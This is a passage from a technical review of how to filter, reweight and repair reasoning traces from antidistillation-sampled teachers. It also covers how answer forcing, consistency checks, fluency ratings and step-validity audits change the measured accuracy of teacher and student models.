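| Llama-3.1-8B, NuminaMath | 32.5% | 35.2% | 33.1% |
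| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 25.2% | 27.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 40.9% | 46.1% | 40.7% |

The filter improved the average in all four cases, by 2.3 to 5.2 points. Some of the largest gains came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Without AMC23, the average gains are between 1.3 and 3.6 points, with the larger ones on NuminaMath.

The same rollouts and the same rule gave almost no benefit when the cuts were random. *EntroCoT* attributes this to random cuts often falling in the middle of a mixed passage, so that the prefix starts with an error and ends with valid work that the smaller model can use. The experiment has no random subset of the same size as a control, but the random-cut sets partly serve as one. They were similar in size and didn't improve the students, so training on less data is unlikely to explain the gain.

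Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, so the rule can reject a good trace by chance. Suppose a trace has no effect and the smaller model solves the problem half the time from every prefix. The probability that none of the four counts is lower than the one before it is then only about 11 percent. If the model solves the problem 99 percent of the time, that probability is 79 percent. Even a helpful trace that raises the true success rate from 50 percent to 65, 80 and then 95 percent passes only about 59 percent of the time. The rule therefore discards many more good traces on problems of middling difficulty than on easy ones. This may partly explain why the filter kept 87 percent of MetaMathQA but only 56 percent of NuminaMath, which is harder. A rule that tolerated small falls would keep more of these traces.

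*Hint Tuning* gives another reason for caution. It gave an ordinary model more and more of a reasoning model's trace and checked after each addition whether the model could solve the problem. In only 25 to 32 percent of problems, the model kept succeeding with every addition after its first success. A useful trace may often include a stretch that temporarily misleads a weaker model.

The filter also needs a lot of computation. Four prefixes with eight rollouts each make 32 continuations per trace, or about 27 million for NuminaMath. Each trace also needs a pass through DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used 96 GPUs for the rollouts and 64 to compute the entropy.

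Reading traces by hand instead is difficult. Another printed example has a table in which people put a cross on each day they can't attend a meeting, and asks which day suits the most people. The trace counts the crosses and picks the day with the fewest, but it finds only six of the table's nine crosses. *EntroCoT* misidentifies the error as counting absences rather than attendance. That method is valid, because the day with the fewest absences is the day the most people can attend.

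### Repairing traces

*EntroCoT* also outlines a repair. A stronger model would rewrite the trace from the first segment that lowered the success rate, and the new version would go back into the dataset if it reached the correct answer and passed the same test. The paper gives no results for this.

Deletion can be enough when the damaged text is easy to separate from the rest. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* reports that deleting repeated passages from antidistillation sampling (ADS) traces before training recovered some of the student's accuracy.

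Deleting lines wouldn't fix the zinc trace, because every line after the missing antacid depends on the error. Changing its last line to 3.67 would make it consistent but wrong. A correct repair has to redo the calculation, which takes about as much work as generating a new sample.

### Giving traces less weight

Allouah and colleagues keep every trace and let its estimated value decide how much it counts. The value of a trace y for problem x is

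v(x, y) = −⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇log p_θ(y | x)⟩

Here θ is the student's current weights and ℓ is its loss on held-out problems. The value is positive if a small training step on the trace would lower that loss. It is the inner product from the derivation of ADS with the sign reversed, so text that ADS favors tends to get a low value.

In each training batch, trace i gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(η · vᵢ) / ∑ⱼ exp(η · vⱼ)

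and the student minimizes the weighted sum of the losses. At η = 0 all traces count equally, and a larger η concentrates training on the most valuable ones. With η = 1 and three traces whose values are 1, 0.5 and −1.5, the weights are 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05.

Every trace stays in the dataset, but the dataset's effective size still shrinks. A common measure of effective size is (∑wᵢ)² / ∑wᵢ², which is about 2.1 for these three traces.

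On GSM8K, a student trained on ADS traces scored 34 percent with uniform weights and 52 percent with these weights. Students trained on ordinary traces scored about 57 percent, so the weights recovered roughly three quarters of the loss. For traces from the product-of-experts rule, which mixes the teacher with a weaker model, the weights raised accuracy from 39 to 49 percent. On MATH, they raised it from 9 to 13 percent for both kinds of altered traces. They made almost no difference for students trained on ordinary traces on either dataset.

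One printed trace with a low value, about the speed of a spaceship, has one sensible sentence followed by the word "raiding" over and over. A high-value trace works out step by step how far a man drives in nine years. But the value measures usefulness to the student, and a trace can be useful overall despite a contradiction. The painter trace, whose reasoning reaches 960 but whose final answer is 1,200, contains a lot of ordinary arithmetic, so it could keep a fairly high weight.

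In an appendix, Allouah and colleagues compared the weights with plain filtering. Their filter removed traces that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row. Filtering added 2.58 points for ADS and 5.46 for the product of experts. The weighted students, trained on the unfiltered traces, were still 15.73 and 12.69 points ahead. These figures come from a separate run with new traces and slightly different settings, so they don't match the main results exactly.

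On ordinary traces, the filter removed only one trace, and the student trained on the rest scored 58.0 percent. The student trained with weighting scored 56.2 percent, so weighting may slightly lower the score when the traces need almost no filtering.

The comparison puts filtering at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the rules catch only crude damage, and neither would flag the fiber and XML trace for repetition. Second, the weights depend on a held-out set that the filtered student never uses. A fairer test would add those held-out examples to the filtered student's training data and include a correctness filter and a consistency filter.

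### When a consistency filter should add something

Filtering is worthwhile mainly when enough traces with correct answers have reasoning that doesn't support those answers. Such datasets can come from strongly altered decoding, questions with few options, problems that needed dozens of attempts, or programs that attach the reference answer to whatever reasoning the teacher wrote. For ordinary mathematics from a strong teacher, inconsistent traces may be so rare that the detector's false alarms outnumber them.

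False alarms do more harm if they fall mostly on hard problems. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 3 percent of consistent traces for easy problems and 15 percent for hard ones. Removing those traces would add to the tilt toward easy problems that the correctness filter has already caused. This is a real risk because reasoning about hard problems is longer and harder to follow. Even on schoolwork, the fine-tuned model that Ikram and colleagues use as a filter often failed to recover the pupil's answer. Checking the discard rate at each difficulty level would reveal the problem.

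A filter's mistakes do much less harm when each problem has several traces. Guha and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question, so a filter that drops five of them still leaves the question in the dataset. When there is only one trace per problem, as in the economics dataset, wrongly dropping a trace removes the problem too.

A consistency filter can also detect only faults that make the reasoning disagree with the answer. Reasoning written to fit a known answer usually agrees with it, so the filter will keep most of it. Lee and colleagues recommend generating the traces without showing the teacher the answer.

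The benefit also depends on what the developer wants from the student model. Some student models gave good answers after training on deliberately wrong reasoning, so filtering may do little for answer accuracy even if it improves the written steps.

None of these experiments directly compares a correctness filter alone with a correctness filter followed by a consistency filter. *EntroCoT* comes closest, but it tests progress towards the answer rather than agreement with it, and its baseline is the full dataset. A direct comparison would start with traces from altered decoding that have already passed a correctness filter. One student would train on the traces that also pass a consistency filter, and another on the traces left after dropping the same number at random from problems of the same difficulty. Any difference between the students would then come from the kind of traces removed, not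 from the size or difficulty of the remaining data.

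## Measuring models when reasoning and answer disagree

Comparing two filters requires scoring the student models trained on the filtered data, and often the teacher too. In antidistillation research, the score is nearly always the share of final answers that are correct. Researchers often get those answers by prompting the model for a final answer after it has stopped writing, which makes the score a poor measure of the reasoning.

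### Answer forcing

Answer forcing works like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes freely until it ends its response or reaches a token limit, often 1,024.
2. A script adds a fixed piece of text to whatever the model has written. It consists of a "Final Answer" heading and the opening of a box.
3. The model continues for up to 32 tokens and fills the box.
4. The script compares the contents of the box with the reference answer.

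Allouah and colleagues add this ending when their teacher generates its traces. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* uses it to score students. Forcing an answer is useful because a model that solves the problem but omits the box, or runs out of tokens one line early, would otherwise get no credit.

If y is the text the model wrote freely and s is the added ending, accuracy under answer forcing is

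∑ᵧ p(y | x) · p(correct | x, y, s)

The sum covers every reasoning trace y, finished or not. The second factor depends on both the problem x and y, so it can be high even when y is useless, because a model that can solve x without written reasoning needs only the answer box.

A script that reads the last boxed answer marks two very different traces from antidistillation sampling (ADS) correct. In the first, Larry walks his dog for half an hour twice a day and feeds it for a fifth of an hour. The teacher adds 60 and 12 minutes, boxes 72, and then writes "xD" over and over. In the second, the beetle trace, the teacher leaves a multiplication unfinished before boxing 1080. Cutting off the end would repair the first trace, which is sound up to the loop, but it wouldn't repair the second, because its argument is never finished.

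In Hartman and colleagues' trace counts on MATH, many ADS traces scored as correct despite hitting the token limit. At least 14 percent of the ordinary traces that hit the limit also scored as correct. Some of these traces must resemble Larry's trace and others the beetle trace, but accuracy doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

They also scored students both ways. These are results for Gemma 3 1B on 2,480 MATH problems.

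| Training traces | Accuracy without forcing | Accuracy with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TARS, 10 sentences deleted | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| ADS, λ = 0.11 | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| ADS, longest correct trace of several | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| ADS, shorter correct traces with repetition removed | 9.2% | 10.5% |

Forcing added about 54 correct answers for the student in the second row, which raised its score by more than a third. It also reversed the order of the last two students. The one trained on long traces is behind without forcing and ahead with it, perhaps because it learned to write long responses that often hit the token limit. The margins are only about 21 and 11 problems, and each student was trained only once, so the reversal could be noise. Still, forcing could change which of two ways of cleaning a dataset scores better, even when the models being compared are the same.

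Answer forcing can also affect the training data. If the forced line stays in the saved trace, the student model trains on it and learns to write unfinished reasoning followed by a correct boxed answer. Saving the forced answer in a separate field prevents this.

### Two accuracies for nearly the same setting

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* reports that the teacher keeps at least 70 percent accuracy on GSM8K for λ up to 0.107. Hartman and colleagues report 26.5 percent at λ = 0.11. Both papers use the same teacher and proxy, and in both the teacher gets close to 90 percent without ADS.

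The small difference in λ can't explain the gap between the two figures, because Hartman and colleagues' teacher is already down to 38.6 percent at λ = 0.08. Someone filtering 5,000 traces by correctness would keep about 1,325 at one figure and at least 3,500 at the other.

Answer forcing is an obvious possible explanation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* labels its comparison of teacher and student accuracy as an answer-forcing evaluation. Hartman and colleagues give forced and unforced scores for some students but only one score for the teacher. If that score is unforced, forcing would have to turn 59 percent of the teacher's failures into correct answers to raise its accuracy to 70 percent. That is a large share, but grade-school problems are easy for this teacher, and a failure may only mean that it looped before boxing an answer.

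The token limit probably isn't responsible. Dao et al. and Allouah et al. stopped their teachers at 1,024 tokens. Hartman et al. must have allowed more on GSM8K, because their strongest ADS traces differ from ordinary ones by an average of 1,344 tokens. A higher limit should normally raise accuracy by giving the teacher room to finish. It could lower accuracy only by allowing more nonsense before a forced answer.

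Temperature accounts for some of the confusion between papers. The exponent in the ADS rule can be rewritten as

log p_T(v)/τ + λΔ̂(v) = (1/τ) · [log p_T(v) + λτ · Δ̂(v)]

so the estimated harm competes with the teacher's own log-probability at a strength of λτ, not λ. The next table orders GSM8K results by that product. It assumes a temperature of 0.6 for the last three rows. Hartman and colleagues used that value on MATH, and Savani and colleagues used it in the setup that *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* follows.

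| Work | λ | τ | λτ | Teacher's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dao and colleagues | 0.0158 | 0.9 | 0.014 | 89.2% |
| Dao and colleagues | 0.0237 | 0.9 | 0.021 | 84.5% |
| Dao and colleagues | 0.0316 | 0.9 | 0.028 | 79.1% |
| Allouah and colleagues | 0.052 | 0.6 | 0.031 | 82.1% |
| Dao and colleagues | 0.0395 | 1.0 | 0.040 | 66.3% |
| Hartman and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.048 | 38.6% |
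| *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* | 0.107 | 0.6 | 0.064 | at least 70% |
| Hartman and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.066 | 26.5% |

Three of the four papers now fall roughly along one curve. The exception is *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, which reports higher accuracy at λτ = 0.064 than Dao and colleagues do at 0.040, though both use answer forcing. Dao and colleagues' higher temperature may explain part of the difference, since λτ leaves out the general flattening of the distribution. Even so, answer forcing is unlikely to fully explain why the paper falls off the curve.

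A difference in the size of Δ̂ would fit better. Savani and colleagues' teacher was already down to about 70 percent at a thirtieth of this λ. The size of the gradient could matter, and so could the step ε, which is 0.0001 in one version of their paper and 0.01 in another. In exact arithmetic the choice of ε would hardly change Δ̂, but if rounding erases a very small step, the same λ has less effect. Dividing the two-sided difference by ε instead of 2ε would double Δ̂.

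The cause is unknown. Hartman and colleagues plan to release their code when their paper is published, and comparing the implementations might reveal the cause. Running both implementations on the same few hundred problems, scoring the saved text with and without forcing, and recording the typical size of Δ̂ would distinguish between the explanations. Until then, neither 70 nor 26.5 percent is safe to quote as the accuracy of ADS at λ ≈ 0.11.

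### Accuracy after incoherent reasoning

Dao and colleagues use the term "anti-distillation hacking" for a teacher model giving a correct answer after degraded reasoning. This is a problem for evaluation because an anti-distillation method looks good if the teacher's accuracy stays high and the student's falls. A teacher that writes gibberish and then the right answer can meet both criteria.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write this standard as two inequalities. With T for the teacher, S for a student trained on ordinary traces, and a prime for the altered versions, a method succeeds if

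Acc(S) − Acc(S′) > δ and Acc(T) − Acc(T′) ≤ ε

where δ is large and ε, which here has nothing to do with the step size in ADS, is small. Replacing all the reasoning with random words and leaving the answers alone could satisfy both. They therefore add a separate requirement that the altered trace keep its meaning and quality.

"Hacking" is slightly misleading because the ADS rule has no term for the teacher's accuracy, so it can't optimize for it. Researchers do the selecting when they try several strengths and report those with the best pair of accuracies.

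Because accuracy doesn't measure fluency, Dao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the fluency of traces from 1 to 100 while ignoring the mathematics and the final answer. These are the mildest and strongest settings they tried for each method.

| Questions and method | Teacher's accuracy | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, ADS, mildest | 69.5% | 87.7 |
| MMLU, ADS, strongest | 62.3% | 42.5 |
| MMLU, temperature 0.90 | 70.0% | 88.0 |
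| MMLU, temperature 1.50 | 64.0% | 23.6 |
| GSM8K, ADS, mildest | 89.7% | 96.5 |
| GSM8K, ADS, strongest | 64.8% | 47.8 |

On MMLU, raising the temperature lowered the teacher's accuracy by 6 points and its fluency by 64. Accuracy fell much less because the questions are multiple-choice, so the teacher only has to get one letter right at the end. This pattern appears with both plain temperature sampling and ADS, which is another reason to treat it as a fault in the measurement rather than an effect of one method.

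Fluent text can still be wrong, so Dao and colleagues also read traces by hand. They compared ADS with their own trained adapter, CALA, on 50 GSM8K problems at about 79 percent teacher accuracy. With the method labels hidden, they marked whether the substantive steps were correct, whether the final answer followed from the reasoning, and whether the reasoning was complete enough to verify. They called a trace strictly valid if it passed all three checks.

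| | ADS | CALA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps correct | 31 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Answer follows from reasoning | 42 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Complete | 45 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Strictly valid | 31 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Correct answer, reasoning not valid | 9 of 40 | 6 of 42 |

For ADS, a correctness filter would keep 40 traces, 9 of which have flawed reasoning. With so few traces, the true share of flawed ones could be anywhere from about 12 to 38 percent. The difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

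Checking the steps would have caught more invalid traces in this sample than checking consistency. As many traces passed the check on steps as passed all three checks, so every trace with correct steps also passed the other two. Checking the steps would have caught all 19 invalid traces, including the 8 inconsistent ADS traces, while a perfect consistency filter would have caught only those 8. The consistency check would add more in a sample where more traces had sound calculations followed by unrelated answers.

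### Judging whether steps can be checked

Reading traces by hand doesn't scale, so Allouah and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate them from 1 to 5. A 5 means every step is identifiable, relevant and checkable, and a 1 means the trace has no reasoning a reader could audit. The rubric excludes length and style. Under this rubric, Sonnet rated their product-of-experts traces higher than ADS traces.

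They compared the judge with one human rater on 30 traces, drawn evenly from ordinary decoding, ADS and the product of experts. The rater used the same rubric and didn't know which method had produced each trace. The quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.76. For ratings i from the human and j from the judge, this is

κ = 1 − ∑ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / ∑ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of traces that received that pair of ratings, and Eᵢⱼ is the expected number if the judge's ratings were shuffled among the traces. Squaring makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point one. A kappa of 0.76 means the squared disagreement was 24 percent of what shuffling would give.

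The average error was 0.40 points, or 12 points in total over the 30 traces. If no rating was off by more than one point, the judge was exactly right on 18 traces, too generous on about 8, and too harsh on about 4.

That is decent agreement for a five-point scale, but an estimate from 30 traces is imprecise. Treating kappa like a correlation gives a range of roughly 0.55 to 0.88. Only one person rated the traces, so we also don't know how well two people would agree. Sampling evenly from three methods probably raises kappa, because an ordinary trace and a badly damaged one are easy to tell apart. Agreement could be much lower among the ten ADS traces alone, which are the ones where a data builder most needs the judge.

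A step can also be easy to check and still be wrong. "Noah sold four large paintings for $240" is identifiable, relevant and easy to check against the problem, where the number is eight. The painter trace that concludes $960 could therefore score well on this rubric. It would lose marks in the medical audit, where judges marked individual steps as correct or wrong.

### Scores before and after further training

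A student's score also depends on whether researchers measure it before or after reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on ADS traces at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent of its original value. All three students did worse than one trained on ordinary traces. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up, but the damage from the strongest setting remained.

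The student is tiny, and the comparison covers only mathematics. It measures only whether answers are correct, so the students' reasoning may not have recovered along with their accuracy. Reinforcement learning on correct answers can make reasoning and answer disagree more often, as Jia and colleagues found on visual benchmarks. A developer who plans a reinforcement learning stage like this should score the student before and after it.

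### Four numbers to report

Four measures together would give a much better description of a teacher or student than one accuracy:

- **Stated-answer accuracy** is the share of all problems for which the model wrote the right answer without forcing.
- **No-answer share** is the share of all problems for which it wrote no answer without forcing.
- **Agreement rate** is the share of traces with a stated answer whose reasoning implies that same answer. Reasoning that implies nothing counts as disagreement.
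- **Step validity** is the share of traces without a wrong substantive step, in a random sample of those with a correct and supported answer.

The last measure uses a sample because people or an expensive judge must read the steps. In this invented example, a teacher solves 1,000 problems under each of two decoding settings.

| Traces | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer, reasoning implies it | 520 | 690 |
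| Right answer, reasoning implies another | 50 | 10 |
| Right answer, reasoning implies none | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong answer, reasoning implies it | 90 | 220 |
| Wrong answer, reasoning doesn't imply it | 60 | 20 |
| No stated answer, forced answer right | 90 | 30 |
| No stated answer, forced answer wrong | 110 | 20 |

If forcing leaves the stated answers unchanged, both settings score 74 percent with it. The other measures separate them:

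| Measure | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with answer forcing | 74% | 74% |
| Stated-answer accuracy | 65% | 71% |
| No-answer share | 20% | 5% |
| Agreement rate | 610 of 800, or 76% | 910 of 950, or 96% |
| Step validity, from 100 traces read | 90% | 95% |

A correctness filter that accepts forced answers would keep 740 traces from either setting. In setting A, the reasoning supports the stated answer in only 520 of them, and about 468 of those would also have valid steps. In setting B, the reasoning supports the answer in 690, and about 656 of those would also have valid steps. Setting B's teacher produces more wrong answers that follow from its reasoning, and the filter removes those traces, but it keeps most of the faulty traces from setting A.

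In practice the agreement rate comes from a detector, and the detector's errors need correcting for. If it flags a share F of the traces, catches a share c of the inconsistent ones and wrongly flags a share f of the consistent ones, the true inconsistent share is

(F − f) / (c − f)

With c = 90 percent and f = 5 percent, the detector would flag about 8.6 percent of setting B's 950 traces. Without correction, that would imply 91 percent agreement. The correction gives an inconsistent share of 4.2 percent, which matches the 40 traces in the table. Both c and f have to be measured on traces like the ones being scored. If the real false-alarm rate were 8 percent and the builder used 5, they would estimate that 3.5 percent of a perfectly consistent dataset was inconsistent.
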